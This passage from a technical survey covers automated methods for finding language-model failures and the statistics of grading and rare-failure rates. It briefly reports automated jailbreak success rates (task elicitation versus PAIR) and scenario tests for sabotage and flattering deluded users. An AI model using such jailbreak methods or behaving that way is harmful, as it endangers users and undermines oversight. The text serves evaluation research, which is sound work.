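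GPT-4 then wrote 2,400 queries by combining the eight patterns with 30 random Wikipedia titles. Chen and colleagues removed 565, including queries that didn't follow their pattern or had no single right answer. GPT-4 answered 45% of the remaining 1,835 correctly.

| Pattern | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Manipulating text | 9.2% |
| Complex counting or identification | 22.4% |
| Confusion about times or specific events | 38.3% |
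| Recursive and unusual patterns | 41.7% |
| Complex sentence structure | 57.4% |
| Bias towards well-known information | 65.6% |
| Assuming that something exists | 67.6% |
| Complex logic and paradoxes | 68.1% |

The bias towards well-known information is much like the tendency to favor likely text that McCoy and colleagues predicted from how models are trained. GPT-4 identified this bias from a list of its own mistakes.

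Other models did even worse on these queries, although the queries targeted GPT-4. GPT-4o got 32% right, Claude 3 Sonnet 24% and Llama 3 70B 23%. This suggests that the models share many weaknesses, but the comparison probably favors GPT-4, because it helped people write the correct answers and graded the other models.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small Llama 2 model on 500 of the queries. Its accuracy on 1,000 others rose only from 7.4% to 10.4%, mostly because it got better at questions about things that don't exist. Its accuracy on text manipulation fell from 1.3% to zero. The researchers suspect that tokenization causes the difficulty with text manipulation. A model receives text as tokens, so it has no direct access to the letters in a word.

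### One query through the whole loop

In the counting pattern, for example, the seeds were queries on which GPT-4 had failed to count or pick out parts of a text. GPT-4 then used these queries to describe the pattern as tasks that involve identifying specific elements in complex sentences.

The author generated a query from this description and a subject. It wrote that the baseball player Joey Votto "is known for his exceptional plate discipline and ability to get on ...". The query asks how many words in that sentence have "e" as their third letter and end in "n". The author added the idea of using letter positions, which the description had not mentioned.

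The correct answer is zero. "Joey" is the only word with "e" in third place, and only "known" and "on" end in "n". Suppose the model under test answers "one" and gives "known" as the word. The grader compares this with the correct answer and records a failure.

In the summary step, a person might comment that the model checked the last letter of "known" but ignored the third. The author could then extend the pattern to say that a query should put two conditions on the same word.

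The next queries can vary one thing at a time. A tester could ask only how many words end in "n" (two), ask only how many have "e" as their third letter (one), or keep both conditions and use a new sentence. If the model fails only when the conditions are combined, its problem is with combining them. If it fails on all of these queries, it probably can't read the letters reliably. These queries are easy to mark because a few lines of code can work out every correct answer. Newer reasoning models often spell words out letter by letter, so a tester today would probably need longer texts or more conditions.

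### Adapting to the model's answers

*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human comments with the tested model's own record. Its method, first called adaptive evaluations, starts by running the tested model on an existing benchmark. The model that writes the test questions then sees groups of benchmark questions with the tested model's answers, whether each answer was right, and its written reasoning. It proposes a weakness and writes new questions to test for it. Software filters these for difficulty, correctness and variety, keeping only questions that the tested model gets wrong. Another model groups the remaining questions and describes each group in a sentence or two.

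The researchers profiled five models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on subjects from contract law to politeness in four languages. They found hundreds of weaknesses. For example, o3-mini was more likely to accept a false claim if the query repeated it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overestimated the link between progress in quantum computing and progress in artificial general intelligence.

The second of these came from forecasting questions, where the true answer may not arrive for years. Brown and colleagues avoided the wait by checking whether a model's forecasts fit together. If a is the model's probability for event A, b its probability for B given A, and c its probability that both happen, then c should equal ab. They score the violation as

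v = |ab − c| / √( ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + β )

where β is a small constant. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance, B a 40% chance if A happens, and both together 35%. The last figure should be 20%, and v is about 0.26. On questions that adapted to the model, inconsistency scores were about twice as high as on the fixed set used as the baseline.

Showing the question writer the model's reasoning made the new questions harder in law, where answers need a lot of reasoning. It generally made no difference for questions about common misconceptions or for judging politeness. Testers who have to pay for the reasoning, or can't get it, may therefore lose little by doing without it on some subjects.

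The method also did well at getting models to produce harmful content. With the same author model, it succeeded on 32% of 50 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 12% for PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting an attack until it works. But the comparison favored the method, because its author model could see attacks that had succeeded before.

### Exploring without seeds, and searching an encyclopedia

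A loop can also start with almost no information about a model's weaknesses. In Automated Capability Discovery, or ACD, the author begins with trivial tasks such as repeating "Hello, world!". Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe how it goes on from there:

- The author sees a random sample of the tasks in an archive and proposes a new type of task, written as a program with instructions and a scoring rule.
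- It checks its proposal for mistakes, looks at how easily the model under test solves it, and adjusts the difficulty.
- Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the author decides whether the proposal is interestingly different. If not, it drops it.
- The model under test tries the task several times. The archive lists it as a capability if the model consistently succeeds and as a failure if it consistently fails.

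GPT-4o wrote the tasks and was also the model tested on them. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each, which fell into 25 broad groups. One task was to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalize each word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o reversed and capitalized the words but did not replace "dog". The main attraction of letting a model explore freely is that it produces tests like this one, which few people would think to write.

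Free exploration is a slow way to find gaps in factual knowledge. The model writing the queries can only write questions about facts it has learned, and it gets no hint about which ones the tested model lacks. Stochastic error ascent (SEA), introduced in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025), instead takes its facts from 7.1 million Wikipedia pages containing 28.8 million paragraphs. It assumes that a model that lacks one fact probably lacks similar ones too.

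The search begins with 40 random paragraphs. For each one, GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions and rephrases them to make 25 in all, so that the result doesn't depend on one awkward wording. If the model under test gets more than half of them wrong, the paragraph counts as a "source error". The program then finds the 50 paragraphs closest to each source error, searching first among page summaries and then among the paragraphs of the best-matching pages. It picks 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random and tests the model on those.

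Some source errors lead nowhere, and SEA drops them. It records which later errors each one led to and computes

π(p) = (1/|Desc(p)|) · Σ T(v), summed over v in Desc(p)

where Desc(p) is the set of errors that can be traced back to paragraph p, and T(v) is the share of questions about paragraph v that the model gets wrong. If π(p) falls below 50%, the search stops using p as a starting point.

Song and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and report that SEA found 40.7 times as many knowledge errors as ACD on the same budget. That figure is the average of the ratios for seven models, which range from 16 for DeepSeek-R1 to 82 for GPT-4o, where ACD found only three errors. Across all seven, SEA found 1,779 errors and ACD found 56, a ratio of about 32. ACD also had no encyclopedia to draw on, and the two methods count different things, since an error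 is a paragraph for SEA and a failed task for ACD.

AutoBencher is a fairer baseline because it also builds questions from Wikipedia pages. With equal numbers of questions, the eight models got about 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's. SEA still improves on AutoBencher, but by far less than the 40.7 figure. Its larger advantage over AutoBencher is cost. Each error costs 0.6 cents to find with SEA, 5.4 cents with AutoBencher and about $3.60 with ACD.

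### Tree search over queries with checkable answers

SEA follows similar text and can't deliberately leave a region it has exhausted for a new one. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses at every step whether to look for new topics or explore a known one further. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games.

ProbeLLM keeps two trees. Each point in a tree is a query that the model under test has already answered, and its branches are new queries based on it. In the "macro" tree, the model that writes the queries looks at typical queries from each topic covered so far and writes one on a different topic. In the "micro" tree, it changes a detail of one query, such as a name or a number, to see whether the failure persists.

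To choose where to go next, the program gives each branch v of a point u the score

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β · √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N is the number of times the search has tried a point, and E(v) is the number of failures that came from branch v. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures, and the second favours branches that the search has hardly tried. Suppose the search has tried u 12 times and β is 0.5. A branch with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.85, while one with a single failure in 2 tries scores 1.06. The search takes the second branch because two tries are too few to judge it by.

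ProbeLLM only uses queries with definite correct answers. The model that writes the queries can run Python code or search the web to work out an answer, which reduces the risk of counting its own mistakes as failures of the tested model. Software then groups the failures by kind of error as well as by subject. A model describes each group after seeing typical failures, borderline failures, and similar queries that the tested model got right, which help show where the weakness stops.

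Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 models, starting from five standard benchmarks and allowing 100 steps per benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote the queries. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 36% to 46% of them, depending on the benchmark, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B failed on 71% to 90%. The researchers also tested the Llama model with AutoDetect, an earlier program for finding weaknesses, and PAIR, which is a weak comparison because its purpose is to get around safety training. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the Llama model failed on 80% of ProbeLLM's queries, 50% of AutoDetect's and 41% of PAIR's.

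The groups of failures are more useful to a developer than these percentages. ProbeLLM found 11 groups for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the model's failures on the original benchmarks formed only two. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the numbers were 10 and four. However, in the five models for which the paper gives figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures belonged to no group.

### Guided and random generation compared

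A search method can look good because a strong model writes its queries, even if the search adds nothing. Testing for this requires having the same model write queries with and without guidance, as Google DeepMind's *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does. *ProEval* uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the outcome at a new point from outcomes at similar points. For any query x, it gives a predicted failure score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). It learns which queries are similar from other models' past results or from the queries' wording.

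ProEval considers only queries for which

μ(x) + β · σ(x) ≥ λ

where λ is the score that counts as a failure and β sets how much benefit of the doubt an uncertain query gets. Among these it picks the ones with the greatest uncertainty, so it looks for failures in places it hasn't yet explored. The author then receives the chosen queries as examples and writes a harder one. In another version, it also has to move the difficulty to a new topic, which the program chooses with a rule similar to ProbeLLM's.

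In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 100 queries per run and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. One set of queries imitated StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several facts to answer, and the other imitated grade-school math problems. The ranges in the table cover two ways of measuring how similar queries are.

| How Gemini 3 Pro wrote the queries | Share failed, StrategyQA style | Share failed, mathematics |
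|---|---|---|
| Freely, with no examples | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| From random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| From examples likely to fail | 33.0–40.3% | 20.7–27.7% |
| From such examples, on a chosen topic | 26.0–33.0% | 20.7–31.3% |

In mathematics, guidance roughly tripled or quadrupled the number of failures. Random examples didn't help, so the gain came from the choice of examples. The StrategyQA results are less clear, and one guided version did worse than unguided generation. This may be because Gemini 3 Pro is unusually good at writing such questions without guidance. When GPT-5 wrote the queries, 15% of the unguided ones caused failures, compared with 40% to 43% of the guided ones.

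Guidance also helped against a stronger model, GPT-5, which failed on 3.2% of the free mathematics queries and 15% to 21% of the guided ones. A tester who generates queries at random wastes more of them as models improve.

### Choosing the author

Having the model under test write the queries is convenient, and it gives the tester a description of the errors from the model that made them. But the model has to be capable enough. Chen and colleagues found that Self-Challenge worked less well when Llama 3 70B examined its own errors than when GPT-4 did. A model that can't solve a type of problem may also be unable to write a correct answer to it, and there is some evidence that models write tests that are too easy for themselves. SEA and ProbeLLM avoid part of these problems by taking answers from a text or a program.

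Stronger models usually write queries that expose more failures. When Brown and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write forecasting questions for GPT-4o, the inconsistency score was 0.62, compared with 0.33 when Llama 3.1 70B wrote them. In ProEval's topic-based version, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 41.5% of the StrategyQA-style queries written by GPT-5 and 26.3% of those written by the small model Gemma 3.

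ProbeLLM gave the opposite result. GPT-5.2 failed on 32% of queries written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but on 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model. Llama may have found better weak spots, but it may also have written more faulty questions. If Llama supplied a wrong answer to a question, a correct response from GPT-5.2 would count as a failure. The failure rate alone is therefore not enough to decide which model should write the queries.

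The choice of model also affects which test tasks are written. With GPT-4o under test, ACD found 1,330 new tasks when GPT-4o wrote them and 2,873 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Claude's tasks formed 46 groups, compared with 25 for GPT-4o's, and included stranger ideas, such as a language for a species that navigates by echoes. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models together to write the tasks. That seems sensible, since it is hard to tell from a model's own queries which kinds it fails to produce.

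### Keeping the queries varied

Models repeat themselves when they write many queries. In Self-Challenge, the queries became more and more alike unless the researchers supplied a subject for each one. ProEval shows that this repetition is easy to miss, because queries on different topics can still be much alike in other ways. On StrategyQA, freely generated queries were spread almost perfectly evenly across topics but scored only 0.57 for variety in meaning, where 1 is the most varied. Guided generation scored between 0.95 and 1.

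Most remedies work in one of two ways. Some give the model writing the queries a new starting point, such as a random Wikipedia title in Self-Challenge or an unexplored topic in ProbeLLM. Others throw away queries that are too close to earlier ones, as ACD does. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of ACD's proposals were still new, so it had probably not run out of tasks.

A more varied set of queries yields fewer failures per query. When ProEval picked existing StrategyQA questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed likely to get wrong, the model failed on 46% to 48% of them. That was a higher rate than with any method that wrote new queries, but the questions were also the least varied. A search can also concentrate on certain subjects as it runs. In Brown and colleagues' forecasting search, the share of questions about sports, politics and economics fell over time, while the share about technology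 and AI stayed high. This may suit a developer looking for the worst weakness, but one who wants a survey should set a minimum number of queries for each subject.

### Generating whole scenarios

Unwanted behaviour often appears only over a long conversation or while a model is using tools, so a single question may not reveal it. Programs such as Bloom, which Anthropic released as open source in December 2025, therefore generate whole scenarios. The tester describes a behaviour, such as sabotaging a task or flattering a user who has delusions. One model works out what the behaviour would look like, and another generates situations in which it might occur. A model then simulates the user and the results of any tools while the model under test responds. Finally, a grader scores how strongly the behaviour appears in the transcript.

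Bloom writes new scenarios each time, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test. Results may also vary between runs because the scenarios differ, so a tester comparing models should use the same settings for each and enough scenarios to average out this variation. Unlike the searches above, Bloom starts from a behaviour that someone has already thought of. Human red teams, who try to break a model by hand, often do too.

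### Why the share of generated queries that fail is not the failure rate

*ProEval* and *PROBELLM* report the percentage of generated queries that a model fails, under the names "failure rate" and "error rate". It is easy to mistake this for the failure rate that users will experience. The two are averages over different populations. The failure rate in use weights each query's elicitation probability p(x) by how often users send the query. The other figure weights it by G(x), how often the author produces the query:

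share of generated queries that fail = Σₓ G(x) · p(x)

The search is meant to put as much of G as possible where p is high, so the better it works, the further this share rises above the failure rate in use.

Suppose letter puzzles like the one about Joey Votto make up one in 10,000 of users' queries, and a model fails on 78% of them, as GPT-4 did on that pattern, and on 0.1% of everything else. Its failure rate in use is then about 0.108%. If a search finds the puzzles and generates only those, the measured failure rate will be 78%. If half the queries it generates are puzzles, the measured rate will be 39%. If the developer completely fixes the model's failures on the puzzles, the measured rate may fall to almost nothing, but the rate in use will fall only to 0.1%.

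The measured failure rate can change with the search method and the model that writes the queries, even when the tested model stays the same. No single measurement can therefore be taken as the tested model's failure rate. GPT-5.2 failed on 32% of ProbeLLM's queries when one model wrote them and 46% when another did. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 7.3% of the mathematics queries that Gemini 3 Pro wrote freely and on up to 31.3% of the guided ones.

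Filtering the queries also lowers measured accuracy. Self-Challenge dropped patterns that GPT-4 handled well, so GPT-4's 45% accuracy is partly a result of that selection. Task elicitation keeps only questions that the model got wrong, so the model's failure rate on the final set is 100% by design.

Letting a model write queries freely doesn't solve this, because its queries are still not a sample of what users send. It may write clean, complete questions, while people send typing errors, half-finished thoughts and long documents. The tested model could then fail less often on these queries than it does in actual use.

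The percentages are more useful for comparing models, if every model gets the same queries and nobody has fitted those queries to one of the models. ProbeLLM's figure fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2. The newer model is clearly better, but the search adapted to each model, so the ratio between the two figures has no simple meaning.

ProEval treats finding failures and estimating a rate as separate tasks. To find failures, it picks queries that are likely to fail. To estimate the average score on a benchmark, it picks queries whose results will most reduce uncertainty about that average, whether or not they are likely to fail. That average gives only the failure rate on the benchmark. To estimate the failure rate in actual use from generated queries, a tester has to know how often the model writing them produces each kind of query compared with how often users send it, and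 reweight the results accordingly. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of query that users send but the model never writes.

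## Deciding which answers are wrong and what the tests missed

Every count of failures depends on the grader that marks the answers. A model can write and answer 100,000 test queries far faster than people can mark them, so testers usually have another model do the marking. This works well when failures are common, but the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real failures when those are rare.

### When false flags outnumber failures

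Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of queries, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the grader flags all 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good answers, so about ten of every eleven flags are false. A tester who treated every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

In general, let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader flags, and a the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Then

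share of flags that are real = s·f / (s·f + a·(1 − f))

For a given failure rate, the share of a grader's flags that are correct depends only on how often it flags wrong answers relative to how often it flags right ones. A grader that misses some failures but rarely flags right answers can therefore be more useful than one that flags many answers of both kinds. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows how low the share of correct flags can be when models look for made-up citations. If 2% of citations are fake, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, so a person would have to check about 25 flags to find one fake.

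*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of model graders at MagicSchool AI, whose software serves millions of teachers and students. Over six months, the graders made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures, of which a second model confirmed only 6%. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not got worse.

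The company made three changes. It ran most graders several times and reported a failure only if every run agreed, it chose the best grader model for each kind of failure, and it rewrote the instructions so that only clear, serious faults counted. On 2,482 test cases, the share of flags that marked real failures rose from 24 in 4,002 (0.6%) to 43 in 88 (49%). The new graders also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set, but the team had designed these to be unmistakable, so the graders may still miss subtler ones. The new instructions also changed what counted as a failure, so failure rates from before and after are not comparable.

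### What a second check changes

If a second grader also flags 1% of good answers, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the first grader's, it will repeat only about 10 of the 999 false flags. But graders tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two graders with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong:

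P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. They measured an average ρ of 0.25 when pairs of models judged the same false claims. The table assumes the same value for false flags, and that no check misses a real failure.

| Check on the 1,099 flags | Real failures | False flags left | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999 | 9% |
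| Second grader, unrelated errors | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Second grader, errors correlated at 0.25 | 100 | 257 | 28% |
| A careful person | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Adding more graders soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of statements relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k graders are worth is

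effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine graders are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar graders could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about these items too, so the correlation may be lower on questions with clear answers.

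Checking the flagged answers also doesn't catch the failures that the first grader passed. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small graders were wrong answers accepted as correct. If the grader in the example missed 10 of the 100 failures, those 10 would be among nearly 99,000 answers marked as good. A person would have to read about 10,000 of these to find one. Marking becomes the limiting step because people can review only the flagged answers.

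### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who wants only the failure rate, and not the failures themselves, can try to subtract the grader's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If m is the share of answers that the grader flags, then

f = (m − a) / (s − a)

In the example, m is 1.099%, a is 1% and s is 100%, which gives the true rate of 0.1%. The tester estimates s and a from a sample of answers that people have also marked. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, if the test is very large, about 200 such answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about five percentage points.

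That precision is too low for measuring rare failures. If the tester estimates a as 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate falls to zero, and at 0.9% it doubles to 0.2%. Measuring a to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 38,000 good answers marked by hand. The estimate also becomes less precise when the grader misses failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that the estimate's variance grows with 1/(s − a)², so the variance is about four times as large with a grader that catches only half of the failures as with one that catches nearly all of them.

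The same difficulty arises when a tester only has to decide whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces a limit of α on the failure rate with a limit of a + (s − a)α on the flag rate, where a is the share of correct answers flagged and s is the share of wrong answers flagged. If a is 1% and s is 100%, a limit of 0.1% becomes 1.099%, while a model that never failed would still have 1% of its answers flagged. Lowering a, by having people or a more exact check review the flags, is usually better than correcting for it afterwards.

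### Marking without an answer key

Testers have four main ways to mark answers when nobody has written out the correct ones.

| Way of marking | What it catches | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the answer | Any wrong result on a task with exact rules | Mistakes in the program or in the wording of the query |
| Check with a tool | Code that fails its tests, claims that a source contradicts | Anything the tests or the source leave out |
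| Compare repeated answers | Guesses and slips that vary from one answer to the next | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Compare answers to related queries | Answers that contradict each other | Wrong answers that fit together |

Computing the answer is the most reliable method when possible, as with the letter puzzles that GPT-4 wrote for itself. But it limits the test to tasks that a short program can do, which may not be the tasks users care about. Tools work on more tasks, but a search engine can return a page with false information, and a set of software tests can be incomplete. The other two methods need no outside information, so testers can use them on almost any query, but they miss more kinds of errors.

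### Comparing repeated answers

When a model gives different answers to the same query, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked about a birthday, it is probably guessing. If a model gives a particular wrong answer to a query with probability p, then after it has given that answer once, the chance that four more tries all repeat it is p⁴. That is 6% if p is 0.5, 66% if p is 0.9 and 96% if p is 0.99. Comparing repeated answers therefore catches nearly every failure of a model that fails one time in a thousand on every query, but none of the failures of a model that always gives the same wrong answer to one query in a thousand.

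Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the strengths and limits of this method on the small model that Apple builds into its devices, using the version available to outside developers. The model stated about 99% confidence in almost every answer, right or wrong. The researchers took 3,019 confident short answers, 2,161 of them wrong, and trained a program to tell the wrong ones from the right ones using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging words and stated confidence. The program had an AUROC of 0.55, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, so a user reading a single answer would have almost no way to tell whether it was wrong.

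The researchers asked the model each question five times and withheld the answer when the five samples disagreed. On questions with a false premise, such as ones about something that doesn't exist, this cut the rate of confidently made-up answers from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 43% to 83% among the answers that remained, but only 28% of the questions still got an answer. Even when the samples agreed, 17% of these answers were wrong. The audit covers one small model, and the researchers did not record which version they tested.

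Larger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes are repeated in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question from Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. As the models grew, errors that changed between samples became much rarer, while errors that every sample repeated stayed about as common or rose slightly. A detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the changing errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about as good as guessing and sometimes worse.

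On hard questions, a model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the sets, the older model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most frequent answer was wrong in 52% of all sets, so high agreement made an answer only slightly more likely to be right. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options, which suggests that testers should reword or rearrange a query instead of repeating it exactly.

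### Comparing answers to related queries

Rewording is one case of a more general method that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The method needs a rule that if queries x₁, x₂, … are related in a way P, their correct answers must be related in a way Q. The tester asks the queries separately and checks whether the answers satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

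For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to one. GPT-4's forecasts had sums that were off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs, and GPT-3.5's on 52.6%. In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Even the chess program Leela, which plays far better than any human, sometimes gave very different chances of winning for a position and its mirror image.

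The method can find errors that simple repetition misses, because a model may give two contradictory answers with high confidence. When Fluri and colleagues reworded forecasting questions, random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies they found. In chess, a search program found up to nine times more large inconsistencies than random sampling did.

Passing such checks doesn't show that a model's answers are correct, since a consistent set of answers can be entirely wrong. A model can also get better at one check without becoming more reliable. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the adding-up rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but inconsistencies between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

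Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to measure how often two models share an error. They pair opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72," so that exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors without an answer key. It misses the other 4 if both models reject the true claim, because their answers are then as consistent as correct ones. Across the study's datasets, the check found between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text answers. It would find fewer in models trained to be consistent.

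### When the model writes its own tests

A model that writes both the query and the correct answer can make the same mistake when writing the test as when taking it. Programming contests are a good way to measure this because each problem comes with official tests. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, 200 problems from the contest site AtCoder. The models wrote programs to solve the problems and also wrote tests for those programs, where each test was an input and the output a correct program should produce.

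In one version, the models wrote only the test inputs, and a correct human solution supplied the expected outputs. The models' programs passed these tests more often than they passed the official tests, by up to 5%. In the other version, the models also wrote the expected outputs, and the gap grew to as much as 40%.

The smaller gap comes from inputs missing from the models' tests. The larger gap also comes from wrong expected outputs. Suppose a problem asks for the number of days from March 1 to March 10, counting both, and the model leaves out the last day in both its program and its test. The program's output and the expected output are both 9, so the program passes, although the answer is 10. Models sometimes passed all their own tests on hard problems they had failed to solve. Their tests did catch some errors, so they are still worth running.

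The evidence is mixed on whether having a different model write the tests solves this problem. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model always repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model did. A detector that also used a second model's internal activity was better at finding repeated errors, especially when the second model was larger and from another family.

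Other studies found much more overlap, perhaps partly because Tan and colleagues counted only errors that the second model repeated in every sample. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, incorrect programs by different models mostly failed the same tests, while human programmers made more varied mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues used readings of models' internal activity and found that pairing models from different families made little difference. With one method of reading it, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

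Zhang and colleagues found more incorrect programs when they merged the tests of several models. But a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, and the score counted only incorrect programs that failed, so adding tests could hardly lower the score. In practice, extra tests can also reject correct answers.

In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) count both kinds of mistake. They had coding agents write tests for 300 programming tasks, then ran the tests on ten programs per task, five correct and five incorrect. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote tests that worked with a single correct program on 60% of tasks, but sorted all ten programs correctly on only 28%. In half of the failed attempts that the researchers examined, the tests reached the right part of the program but checked it incorrectly. In another third, they left out important cases. For example, one set of tests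 for a poker program never compared a straight from ace to five with three of a kind, so it passed a program that handled that straight incorrectly.

The researchers then told three agents running on the same model to approach each task in different ways. Using the tests from one agent picked at random gained at most one percentage point over having a single agent. Running each agent's tests on the others' programs, and settling disagreements by going back to the task description, gained more than six points. Checking the tests seems to matter more than who writes them. It is safest to take expected answers from a calculation, a trusted document or a person, because wrong ones appear to be the largest part of the blind spot.

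### Errors in human answer keys

People also make mistakes in answer keys. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model will score 95%, and a model that has learned the same mistakes will score higher. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answers caused more than half of the apparent model errors. For example, one answer key gives 2 as the number of bags of cookies, although the question states that there are 14.

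Removing the faulty questions from the benchmark revealed real failures that testers had blamed on bad questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. When the researchers wrote more problems of this kind with prime-number answers, the model made the same error 20% of the time, a pattern regular enough that it would be easy to fix.

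Agreement between models can help find faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models got "wrong" in a benchmark of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which suggested that the key was wrong. But when every model agrees with a wrong key, the question isn't flagged, and Vendrow and colleagues note that their own method would miss it. To find such questions, a person has to read some of those that every model passed.

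## Measuring a failure rate too small to count

Even a perfect grader can't measure a failure rate if the model passes every query in the test. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to write a line of code that compares two secret keys without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality check instead. Both the original model and the retrained one typically had no failures in 2,000 attempts, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

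### What a test with no failures shows

A clean test still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is f and the queries are independent draws from the query distribution, the model passes all n of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

f ≈ 3/n

If a model answers n independent, randomly sampled queries without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate f, using the fact that ln(1 − f) is very close to −f when f is small. After 1,000 clean answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing at the same confidence level that a model fails on fewer than one query in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean answers. For 99%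 confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A model with a true failure rate of one in a million, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing such a test by making at least one error in 300,000 queries. A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs about 474,000 queries to establish the same limit, and has to decide this in advance. If the tester extends the test only after seeing a failure, a model with a true failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

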